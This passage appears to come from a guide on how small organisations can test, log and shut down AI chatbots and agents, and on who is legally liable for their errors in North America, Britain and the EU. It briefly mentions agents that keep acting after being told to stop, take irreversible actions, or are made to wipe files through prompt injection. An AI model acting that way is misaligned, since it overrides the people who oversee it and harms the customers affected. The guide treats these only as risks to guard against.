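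A change of model also makes earlier test results much less useful. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after any significant change to the model, its instructions or the systems around it, and running a smaller set regularly in between. An organisation that builds on an API can often choose a fixed model version, which gives it time to test the next one before switching. A subscriber to a finished product usually depends on the vendor for this and should at least ask for notice of changes.

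### Logs and a way to stop

A useful log records the date, the model version, what the model received, what it produced or did, and who approved it. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited their agents' actions. Without a log, a furniture shop that finds a false refund promise can't tell which other customers received one. A log will contain customers' details, so the shop should delete old entries and restrict who can read it.

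Logs also make up for test questions that are too tidy, because they record what real customers typed, misspellings included. If someone checks 50 randomly chosen conversations each month, the shop will have checked 600 after a year. If all 600 are correct and the system hasn't changed, the failure rate is probably below 0.5%.

The organisation also needs a way to stop the system, and someone on duty who can use it without asking for permission. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, as Yan's example of the inbox shows, so this person should be able to cancel the agent's password or access key. A dental practice also needs another way to take bookings, even if it is only a phone and a paper diary, and a draft message to patients who may have received wrong information. It should practise the shutdown once before an emergency, in case only a former employee has the password.

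### Singapore's guides and the time they take

The Starter Kit is voluntary, and its advice draws on tests by more than 30 companies. It covers five risks: false answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of private data and attacks through prompts. An organisation first decides which risks matter for its use and sets a pass mark for each. It then runs the tests and studies the failures. IMDA wants the pass mark set before testing so that nobody quietly lowers it after a bad result. A testing service for Singapore's government agencies uses a default pass mark of 95% safe answers, but even one seriously harmful answer requires investigation.

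IMDA also offers a free testing tool called Moonshot. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user connects the application, picks a set of tests and the number of prompts, and receives a grade from A to E. Another language model marks the answers in the leak test, and IMDA advises having experts check a sample of such marking. Moonshot saves time on general tests, but it can't supply the right answer to a question about one agency's pet policy.

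The Starter Kit largely leaves agents to future versions, but Singapore launched a separate Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the framework's guidance is to limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help users act responsibly. It also applies to organisations that use somebody else's agent. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that following the framework is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

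The Starter Kit is more than 100 pages long, and a letting agency needs perhaps a quarter of them. The next table gives a rough estimate of the staff time needed to test one chatbot on 100 of the agency's own questions. The estimate is based on three minutes to write each question and its answer, and three minutes to mark each reply.

| Task | First round | After a model change |
|---|---|---|
| Read the relevant parts, choose risks, set pass marks | 4 hours | None |
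| Write questions and correct answers | 5 hours | 1 hour (20 new questions) |
| Run the tests | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Mark the replies | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Fix faults and test again on new questions | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Total | 21 hours | 10 hours |

If the model changes three times and someone spends an hour a month reading logs, the first year's work would take 63 hours, or £1,260 at £20 an hour. Writing and marking 3,000 questions would take 300 hours for a single round, which is more than most small organisations can spare.

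### What a buyer of a finished product should still check

A small organisation may well object that it bought a finished product to avoid this work. If the chatbot saves the agency five hours a week, or 260 a year, checking it takes up about a quarter of the saving. If it saves only one hour a week, checking takes longer than the time saved, and the agency should drop the chatbot or use the model for something that needs almost no testing, such as sorting email. Managers can easily miss this loss of time because they tend not to count supervision as work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that most developers found supervising agents demanding even when their workload fell.

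Small organisations waste effort when they each repeat the same general tests. If 1,000 letting agencies use the same product and each takes ten hours to run identical tests, that adds up to 10,000 hours on something the vendor could do once, and probably better. But an agency still has reason to test how the product handles its own rules and permissions, because the vendor doesn't know them. Model providers' terms also tend to leave this checking to the customer.

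| Check | Who could do it for many organisations | What each organisation still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Known prompt attacks | Vendor or testing firm | Which files and tools its own agent can reach |
| Harmful content | Vendor, using public tests | Subjects its clients raise unusually often |
| Law and practice in the trade | Trade body | Its own prices, policies and exceptions |
| Bias between groups of people | Vendor, with results from many clients | Whether its own selection criteria are fair |
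| Leaks of private data | Vendor or testing firm, for common tricks | Whether its own confidential files stay private |
| Shutdown plan | Trade body, as a template | Whether its own staff can carry it out |

For bias, sharing is close to essential, because a single care agency has too few applicants to tell a biased product from bad luck.

Advai, a British testing company, tested CheckMate, a volunteer-run fact-checking service on WhatsApp, through a Singaporean pilot scheme. According to IMDA, Advai began with public collections of attacks, including 300 samples from one and 100 from another. It then wrote 386 prompts, using tricks such as doctored content and scam-style wording, because the public ones didn't reflect the misinformation people send on WhatsApp. The public tests gave a quick first view, but Advai needed the tailored ones to find weaknesses specific to CheckMate. Few volunteer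 groups could pay for this themselves, which is a good reason for trade bodies and charity networks to arrange it.

A trade body could also combine its members' own tests. If 60 letting agencies each wrote 50 different questions about tenancy law and the same product answered them all correctly, the 3,000 correct answers would put its failure rate on such questions below about 0.1%. Each agency would spend five hours writing and marking questions, instead of the 300 hours it would need to do them all alone. But the agencies would have to use the same model version and much the same settings. An agency that had added its own instructions or attached last year's price list would be using a different product, and the 0.1% estimate would not apply to it.

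## Who answers for the harm under North American and British law

Even a well-tested chatbot is sometimes wrong, and a person who loses money because of it will usually complain first to the organisation they dealt with. The furniture shop's customer has a contract with the shop, and the shop keeps its duties when it hands a task to a supplier, so the customer can claim without working out which company caused the fault. The shop can then try to recover money from its suppliers, but it has to prove its own case in a separate dispute.

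This much is settled in Canada, the United States and Britain. The law is much less clear about when the vendor or the model provider must also answer to the injured person, and some cases that may decide this are at an early stage.

### The bereavement fare

The best-known decision about a chatbot's false promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out applications after travel.

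An Air Canada employee told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be roughly $380 each way. Moffatt then flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for about C$1,640, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, well within the 90 days. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay the difference, and offered a $200 coupon instead.

Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

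Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements: the airline owed a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. Rivers found all five. The link to the correct page didn't help Air Canada, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. The award was $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, or $812.02 in all. (Two slips in the tribunal's addition seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

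The tribunal is the equivalent of a small claims court, as Law360 Canada's *Air Canada’s Chatbot case* notes, so other courts needn't follow its decision. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked and never produced the contract terms that it said protected it. The case therefore doesn't settle whether such terms would have worked, or whether an airline that had tested its chatbot properly would have won. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools. Courts elsewhere would probably still hold a company responsible for wrong information from its chatbot, since a shop would be responsible for a poster with the wrong refund policy on it.

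### What a claimant has to prove

Four legal routes matter most. Each is harder to use against a model provider than against a deployer.

| Route | Against the deployer | Against the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It owed a duty, was careless in choosing, setting up or checking the AI, and so caused the loss | It owed a duty to someone it never dealt with, and careless training, testing or warnings caused the loss |
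| Negligent misrepresentation | Its chatbot gave false information, it had not taken reasonable care, and the claimant reasonably relied on the answer | The provider was itself responsible for the statement |
| Agency | Somebody acting for the deployer, with its authority, caused the harm | The provider took over a task from the deployer and broke the law in doing it |
| Product liability | It sold a defective product that injured someone or damaged property | The model counts as a product and had a defect that did the same |

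A claimant suing a shop for negligence might show that nobody compared the chatbot's answers with the refund policy. A claimant suing the model provider would need to explain what better training would have involved and show that it would have prevented the chatbot's answer despite the vendor's own instructions. Courts are also reluctant to make a company pay a stranger who has lost only money, a reluctance that also protects auditors.

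The loss must also be foreseeable, and lawyers disagree about whether AI failures are. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who suggests that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless someone can explain how the system works. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. One case they cite is *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), in which a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned in the explosion that followed. He won because a burn was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. On this view, a charity needn't have foreseen that its agent would confuse a father with his son, because published reports of agents taking irreversible actions were warning enough. Blycha and colleagues want a legal registry for AI agents, so they have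 some reason to stress the risk to deployers, but their reading of the older cases is conventional.

Misrepresentation fits the sofa customer's claim against the shop well, but not a claim against the model provider, which made no statements about the shop's refunds. The shop might have its own claim against the vendor if it bought the chatbot because a sales page promised that the product "always follows your policies".

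In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, so on the usual view software can't be one, even if engineers call it an agent. A business can sometimes escape a deal that an employee had no authority to make, but it will find that harder when its own software made the offer on its website. A software company can be an agent, however, and job applicants in California are relying on that.

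Product liability looks like the most promising route against a model provider, because in many American states a commercial seller pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. But the rule generally doesn't cover purely financial loss, which rules out the sofa customer, and courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old boy go ahead, without deciding whether the chatbot was defective. In Canada's common-law provinces, a person injured by a product normally has to prove negligence.

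### When a good supplier is defence enough

A small organisation accused of carelessness is likely to reply that it chose a reputable supplier. Two English cases show when this defence works. In *Haseldine v. Daw* (1941), a lift fell and injured a visitor because engineers had repaired it badly. The building's owner wasn't liable, because it had hired competent specialists for work it couldn't judge itself. In *Woodward v. Mayor of Hastings* (1945), a pupil slipped on a school step that a cleaner had left icy. The school's governors were liable, because checking a step for ice takes no expertise.

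A model's resistance to prompt injection is like the lift. A letting agency can't inspect it, and a court may well expect the agency only to choose a model with good published results. The accuracy of the chatbot's answers about the agency's own pet policy is more like the step. This is a prediction, because neither judge was considering language models, but the distinction puts the duty to check on the party that can do it. The defence is also weaker if the supplier had warned against that use, or if the organisation gave an agent unnecessary permissions or kept using the system after complaints.

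American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. A party is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss:

B < P × L

In the earlier example, the letting agency's wrong answers about deposits cost £3,000 a year, and the first year of testing and checking cost £1,260. If that work prevented even half the errors, it would save £1,500, more than it cost, so skipping it looks careless. A sensible court would not demand the same work for a system that only sorts email.

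Taking care is not a defence to some claims. If the chatbot's refund promise became part of the contract, the shop owes the refund however carefully it chose the vendor. An employer can also break discrimination law unintentionally by using a selection method that puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. American lawyers call this disparate impact.

### Job applicants against Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American software vendor, in 2023, alleging that its tools for screening job applicants discriminated by race, age and disability. He did not sue the employers that had turned him down.

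In 2024 the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent. The law firm Akin Gump explains that the judge found it plausible that employers had delegated their traditional job of advancing and rejecting candidates to Workday, and that much depended on how far the software made the decisions. On 22 June 2026 the judge also let claims under California's employment law continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that the court rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on that of its customers; an agent is directly liable for its own part in the discrimination. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately over the age claims.

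These rulings concern what the applicants may try to prove, and no court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. The current dispute is about whether the applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse wider ones, which it says could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers switch on and configure the tools and make every decision themselves, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined. It also says that applicants described the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

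If Workday is right that the employers made every decision, its customers are the obvious defendants. If the applicants are right, they can sue Workday as well as the employers. So a care agency that uses a ranking tool could be sued either way, and it may struggle to get evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias tests from the applicants, because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. A vendor with similar tests may hesitate to show them even to customers, since it could lose that protection by sharing them. An agency should therefore ask for bias results before it signs, and prefer a vendor that produces results it is willing to share.

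Rejected applicants can still sue privately, but they now get less help from the federal government. Maatman and colleagues report that in September 2025, following an executive order, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close disparate impact investigations.

### Colorado from January 2027

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the first American law to put broad duties on developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI, never came into force. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, therefore, neither law binds developers or deployers, although ordinary discrimination and consumer law does.

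The new Act covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It covers software that ranks care workers, but not a chatbot that answers questions about sofas. Developers must describe the intended uses, kinds of training data and known limitations to deployers, and give them instructions for human review. They must also tell deployers about updates likely to affect the results, which would help with unannounced model changes. A model provider can count as a developer if it markets its model for covered software, but not if a vendor builds the model into a recruitment product without the provider's actual knowledge.

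Deployers must tell people beforehand that they use the technology. When a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it. That person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, as far as this is commercially reasonable, by someone who doesn't simply default to the software's output. Deployers and developers must keep records for three years.

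Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) report in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that the legislature dropped the duty of reasonable care against discrimination, compulsory risk programmes and yearly impact assessments. The 2024 Act would have spared many deployers with fewer than 50 employees some of that work. The new Act has no exemption based on size, but a small firm can give the required advance notice through a link on its website. A dental practice is largely exempt except when hiring staff. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give an organisation 60 days to fix a breach before suing, if the breach can be fixed.

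The detailed rules were still in draft in October. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise doesn't bind anyone. The objection is fair, and a small employer shouldn't rely on the promise.

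Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, but a rejected applicant can still sue under existing discrimination law. The Act requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer. Suppose a court awards an applicant $40,000 and finds the vendor 60% at fault and a care agency 40%. If each pays only its own share, the agency owes $16,000. Under *joint and several liability*, which lets an injured person recover the whole loss from any one of several responsible parties, the agency might have to pay all $40,000 and then pursue the vendor. The Act doesn't create this kind of liability, but preserves it where existing law allows it. The Act also voids contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination. An agency that used a product in a way the developer never intended could face the claim alone.

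### California's two approaches

Since 1 January 2026, a Californian statute known as AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, an argument much like Air Canada's. The rule applies to a two-person shop as much as to a model provider. A defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was also at fault. For example, a tutoring company sued over its homework helper could argue that the company that trained the model was also at fault.

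California has also sued a model provider. It filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* on 16 November 2026, less than three weeks ago, after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models, including the one on Hugging Face in July. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it made misleading public statements about safety.

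The claims concern OpenAI's own testing and statements, so a judgment wouldn't directly decide what a shop owes its customers. But if a court found a provider's safety statements misleading, an organisation that had relied on them would have a better argument that it was deceived, at least for the period before the lawsuit. After that, it would be harder to say it had no warning.

### The position in Britain

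Britain has no general statute on liability for AI, so claimants use ordinary law. An AI system can't be sued because it isn't a legal person. Reed and colleagues observe that responsibility for an agent or a machine that fails depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the user took. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a draft statement on AI harms for consultation in January 2026. Any final version would only be guidance.

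Some existing rules are stricter on deployers than negligence law is. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, which applies in England and Wales, a customer who made a contract with a shop because its chatbot said something false doesn't have to prove that the shop was careless. The shop has to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement, which will be difficult if nobody tested the chatbot. Under the Equality Act 2010, a care agency whose ranking tool puts women at a disadvantage has to justify the method, whoever built the tool. People who suffer because a charity mishandled their personal data can claim compensation unless the charity proves that it was in no way responsible.

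British product liability law does much less for these claimants. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer is liable without fault for a defective product that causes death, injury or more than £275 of damage to private property. The Act defines products as goods and electricity, so it probably doesn't cover a model that customers reach over the internet. Even if it did, it wouldn't compensate a lost refund or a lost job. The EU has expressly extended its strict liability to software. The Law Commission of England and Wales began a review of the 1987 Act in 2025, partly because of AI and other digital products, but its recommendations wouldn't change the law until Parliament acted on them.

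A British deployer that pays a claim can ask a court to make another party contribute, but only if that party was also liable to the injured person for the same damage. The furniture shop would therefore have to show that the chatbot vendor, which never dealt with the sofa customer, was also liable to that customer. If it can't, it can recover money only under its contract with the vendor.

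## How European Union law divides liability and duties

British law probably doesn't treat a model that customers reach over the internet as a product, but EU law will from 9 December 2026. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they were careful. The EU's AI Act instead sets duties that organisations must meet whether or not anyone suffers harm. The two laws also define their parties differently, so a small organisation has to work out its position under each.

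### When a small organisation becomes a manufacturer

Under Article 4 of the Directive, an organisation is a manufacturer if it develops a product, has somebody else develop it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its own name on it. Suppose a six-person company in Lyon sells an app for people who look after elderly relatives. The app uses a large provider's model to read doses from photographs of prescriptions, then sets reminders. The Lyon company is the app's manufacturer, although it trained no model. If a pharmacy chain sells the same app under its own name, the chain is a manufacturer too. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the same rule makes companies that sell AI agents under their own brand liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

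An organisation that only uses someone else's AI does not become a manufacturer. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts clients' letters with ChatGPT. However, Article 4 of the Directive counts those who develop a product for their own use as manufacturers, and the Directive covers products that a business puts into service without selling them. Januschewsky, an Austrian communications consultant who also builds software, may therefore be too optimistic in thinking that a business is not the manufacturer of tools it builds and uses only internally. A clinic that builds its own tool for deciding which patients to see first should assume that it is a manufacturer.

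The Directive still applies to a product given away free if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity. The Directive's recitals (its explanatory opening paragraphs), reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), treat products made for a publicly funded service as commercial, so a charity that runs an advice app on a council grant shouldn't count on an exemption. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. But if the Lyon company builds such software into its app, the company is liable for defects in the software, not the volunteers who wrote it.

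Under Article 8, an organisation can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying someone else's product outside the original maker's control. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and changes or increases the danger. Fine-tuning a downloaded general model to advise on medicines could meet this test. Fine-tuning it on 500 polite emails to tenants probably wouldn't, unless it noticeably weakened the model's refusals. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification didn't affect, but this is hard to prove after fine-tuning, which can change behaviour it wasn't meant to change.

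Resellers can also be liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim from the importer, the business that first puts the product on the EU market. A shop further down the supply chain is liable only if the injured person can't identify a responsible company in the EU, asks the shop for a name, and gets no answer within a month. A small reseller can mostly protect itself by recording who supplied each product.

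### Whose losses count

Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to human beings, so a charity or a shop can't use the Directive to recover its own loss. Article 6 limits the kinds of harm that qualify for compensation.

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An app sets the wrong dose and injures a patient | Yes, including treatment costs and lost earnings |
| A companionship chatbot causes a medically recognised illness | Yes |
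| Software destroys a family's photographs | Yes, at least for the cost of restoring them |
| Software switches off a butcher's freezer and spoils the stock | No, because the property is purely professional |
| An agent deletes a charity's client records | No, because the data are professional |
| A chatbot promises a refund the shop doesn't give | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A recruitment product ranks women lower | No, because discrimination alone doesn't count |
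| An agent sends client files to a stranger | No, because a leak is a matter for data protection law |

The Directive does not cover the sofa refund, the deleted client records or the biased ranking, so it will change little for most small organisations. It matters mainly to those whose software can injure someone or destroy private files, such as care companies, clinics and makers of children's apps. It also leaves other claims intact, so the sofa customer can still rely on contract law, a rejected applicant on discrimination law, and the charity's clients on the EU's data protection rules.

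The Directive treats property and data differently when people use them for both work and personal purposes. If faulty software ruins a laptop that a self-employed translator also uses to plan family holidays, the Directive covers the laptop because its use is not exclusively professional. It doesn't cover the loss of a file used for both purposes, because any professional use is enough to exclude data. The Directive also removes the €500 threshold that excluded small claims for property damage.

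### Proving that software was defective

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A chatbot that writes dull letters is not defective in this sense. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which can include careless use, and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't make an unsafe app safe. A model provider's release of a better model doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

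The law is less clear when the harm comes from the words of an answer, because the recitals exclude information from the meaning of "product". In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old law, a newspaper column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours rather than minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company whose chatbot gives similar advice will no doubt cite this case. The claimant can reply that the newspaper printed one mistaken text, whereas a chatbot is software, and software that tends to generate dangerous texts is unsafe. The claimant's argument seems stronger, but no court has yet decided the point under the new law.

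Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability doesn't fall because a third party also contributed to the harm, and the recitals give the example of an outsider who exploits a security weakness. If an attacker uses prompt injection to make an agent wipe a customer's private photographs, the agent's manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker, provided that the weakness made the product defective.

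The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 10 makes this easier through presumptions, which the defendant may rebut. A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of such a defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The recitals include the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

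These rules help the claimant, who knows less about the software than its manufacturer does, but the Lyon company doesn't know how the model works either. It has to disclose only evidence at its disposal, so it can't lose merely for failing to produce the model provider's training records. However, a court could still presume that its app was defective, and the company might have no records to rebut that. The Directive leaves it to national law whether a court can demand evidence from a third party, such as a provider that nobody has sued.

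A claimant normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, with a limit of ten years from the product's release, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. By the time someone sues, the provider may have withdrawn the model, leaving the company unable to run it again to check its behaviour. The company should therefore keep a record of which model version, instructions and settings it used, even after it has deleted customers' messages from its logs.

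### When the defect is in the model

Under the Directive, a component can be intangible, including a connected digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) gives an example from the German government's bill in which a self-driving car crashes because its navigation service fails, and both the carmaker and the navigation company are liable. A model that an app uses through an API to read prescriptions also fits this description of a component.

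Suppose the model reads 5 mg as 50 mg and a customer is badly hurt. Under Article 8, the Lyon company is liable for the whole app, including any defective component it chose to build in. The model provider is also liable, but only if the model was defective and made the app defective. A court might well decide that the model was not defective. People can reasonably expect a medicines app to question a dose ten times higher than usual, but they may not be entitled to expect that a general-purpose model never misreads a doctor's handwriting. In that case, only the app was defective and the company alone is liable.

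Even if the model was defective, Article 11 lets the provider, as the maker of a component, escape liability if it proves that the defect was due to the app's design or to the app maker's instructions to the provider. The defence would be strong if the company had shrunk the photographs to save money, or had told the model never to express doubt. It would be much weaker if the company had sent clear photographs and an update had made the model worse at reading them. The court may rely on the company's logs to decide which account to believe.

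The company has fewer defences than it might expect. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the defect came from software under its control, including updates it allowed a supplier to make. If the company has agreed to receive the provider's model updates and one of them causes a defect, the company is liable. Most countries whose plans are known let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable, but the test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere. The company cannot use this defence merely because none of its six people in Lyon knew about the fault.

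### Who ends up paying

Article 12 makes businesses that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable, so the injured customer can claim the full amount from the Lyon company and leave the company to pursue the provider. Under Article 14, a business that has paid compensation has a right of recourse against the others, on terms set by national law. Article 15 prevents any contract or national law from limiting what the injured person can recover, so neither the app's terms of use nor the provider's liability cap can reduce the customer's claim.

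Under Article 12(2), a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software component into a larger product can agree not to seek recourse against that firm, and the agreement is binding. The firm must be a small enterprise when it first markets the component. In EU terms, that means it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting its partner and linked companies.

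A four-person firm that writes a speech module for a carmaker can therefore ask for a waiver, although the carmaker doesn't have to grant one. The Lyon company doesn't benefit from this rule, because it builds another company's component into its own product. The drafters wanted to encourage small software makers and assumed that the maker of the whole product could bear the loss. That assumption fits a carmaker buying from a four-person firm much better than it fits a six-person company buying from one of the world's richest AI developers.

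The company can lose far more if the provider's liability cap limits its recourse against the provider. Suppose a customer loses €120,000, and national law would put 75% of the loss on the provider and 25% on the company. If the customer claims from the company, the company pays €120,000 and should recover €90,000 from the provider, so it bears €30,000. If a €5,000 cap applies to its recourse, it recovers only €5,000 and bears €115,000. If the customer claims from the provider instead, the provider pays €120,000 and can claim €30,000 from the company, unless their contract requires the company to pay more. Under a valid cap, the company's loss could therefore depend on which business the customer sues.

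There is a reasonable argument that the cap should be unenforceable. Article 12(2) describes one situation in which a manufacturer can give up recourse, and it would seem unnecessary if businesses could always do so. The Directive also bars member states from departing from its level of consumer protection. On this reading, a waiver protects only a small component maker, and a large provider can't use a cap to get most of the same benefit.

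The argument for the cap is stronger. Article 15 forbids limits only "in relation to the injured person", who still receives the full €120,000, and Article 14 leaves recourse to national law. Article 12(2) still has a purpose on this reading, because it guarantees small component makers a valid waiver in every country. Germany's reasoning supports this view. According to the law firm Covington, which compared the national bills in August 2026, the German and Slovak drafts left out Article 12(2), and the German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allowed such agreements.

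The Lyon company might also try to claim in the customer's place. Article 5 allows claims by someone who has taken over an injured person's rights, and the cap could not have bound the customer. This probably wouldn't work in Germany, where a debtor who has paid takes over the claim only to the extent of its right to recourse, and debtors can agree how to divide the debt between themselves. A small firm should therefore assume that the cap limits its recourse, subject to national rules on unfair terms. No court has yet ruled on the question under the new Directive.

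### National laws four days before the deadline

Member states must put the Directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that, as of late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Germany has since put the Directive into national law. According to Januschewsky, the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry took comments on a draft until 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not put a bill to parliament. Where a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far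 as they can.

The new rules apply to products first marketed or used in the EU after 8 December. The old law, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product, still covers an app that went on sale in November until somebody substantially modifies it. A software update can count as such a modification, so a company can come under the new law by updating an app it already sells.

National laws will also differ. Covington and Reed Smith both report that Finland will not let manufacturers defend themselves by arguing that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany and most other countries that had published plans will. A small company that sells one app across the EU may therefore have this defence in Germany but not in Finland. The Finnish and Swedish proposals may also make it easier to claim that proof is excessively difficult, which Reed Smith suggests could conflict with the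 Directive.

For purely financial loss and discrimination, claimants still depend mostly on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about bringing such rules back. Any new proposal would take years to affect a claim.

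### "Provider" and "deployer" in the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a provider is an organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. OpenAI is the provider of its models, but a six-person firm that builds a recruitment product on one of them is the provider of that product, and the Act calls such a firm a "downstream provider". A care agency that subscribes to the product is a deployer.

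The next table compares the two laws for a small organisation in five situations.

| What the organisation does | Product Liability Directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribes to a vendor's product | Not a manufacturer | Deployer |
| Sells a vendor's high-risk product under its own name | Manufacturer | Provider |
| Builds and sells a service on an API | Manufacturer | Provider of the system |
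| Fine-tunes a downloaded model and sells the result | Manufacturer if the change is substantial, or if it builds a new product | Provider of any system it builds, but rarely of the model |
| Uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants | Not a manufacturer merely by using it | Probably provider of a high-risk system |

"High-risk" is a legal category that includes systems for hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 25 of the AI Act makes an organisation the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A care agency that pastes forty CVs into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose, and may take on duties meant for a software company. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to help by supplying information, but not if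 it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The agency would be safer with a product whose vendor designed it for recruitment and accepts the provider's role.

### What model providers must disclose

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to explain the model's capabilities and limitations to organisations that intend to build it into their own systems. The explanation must be good enough for them to meet their own duties, though the provider can protect its trade secrets. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The right to this information covers a vendor that builds on an API but not a dental practice that subscribes to the vendor's product, so the practice depends on whatever the vendor passes on.

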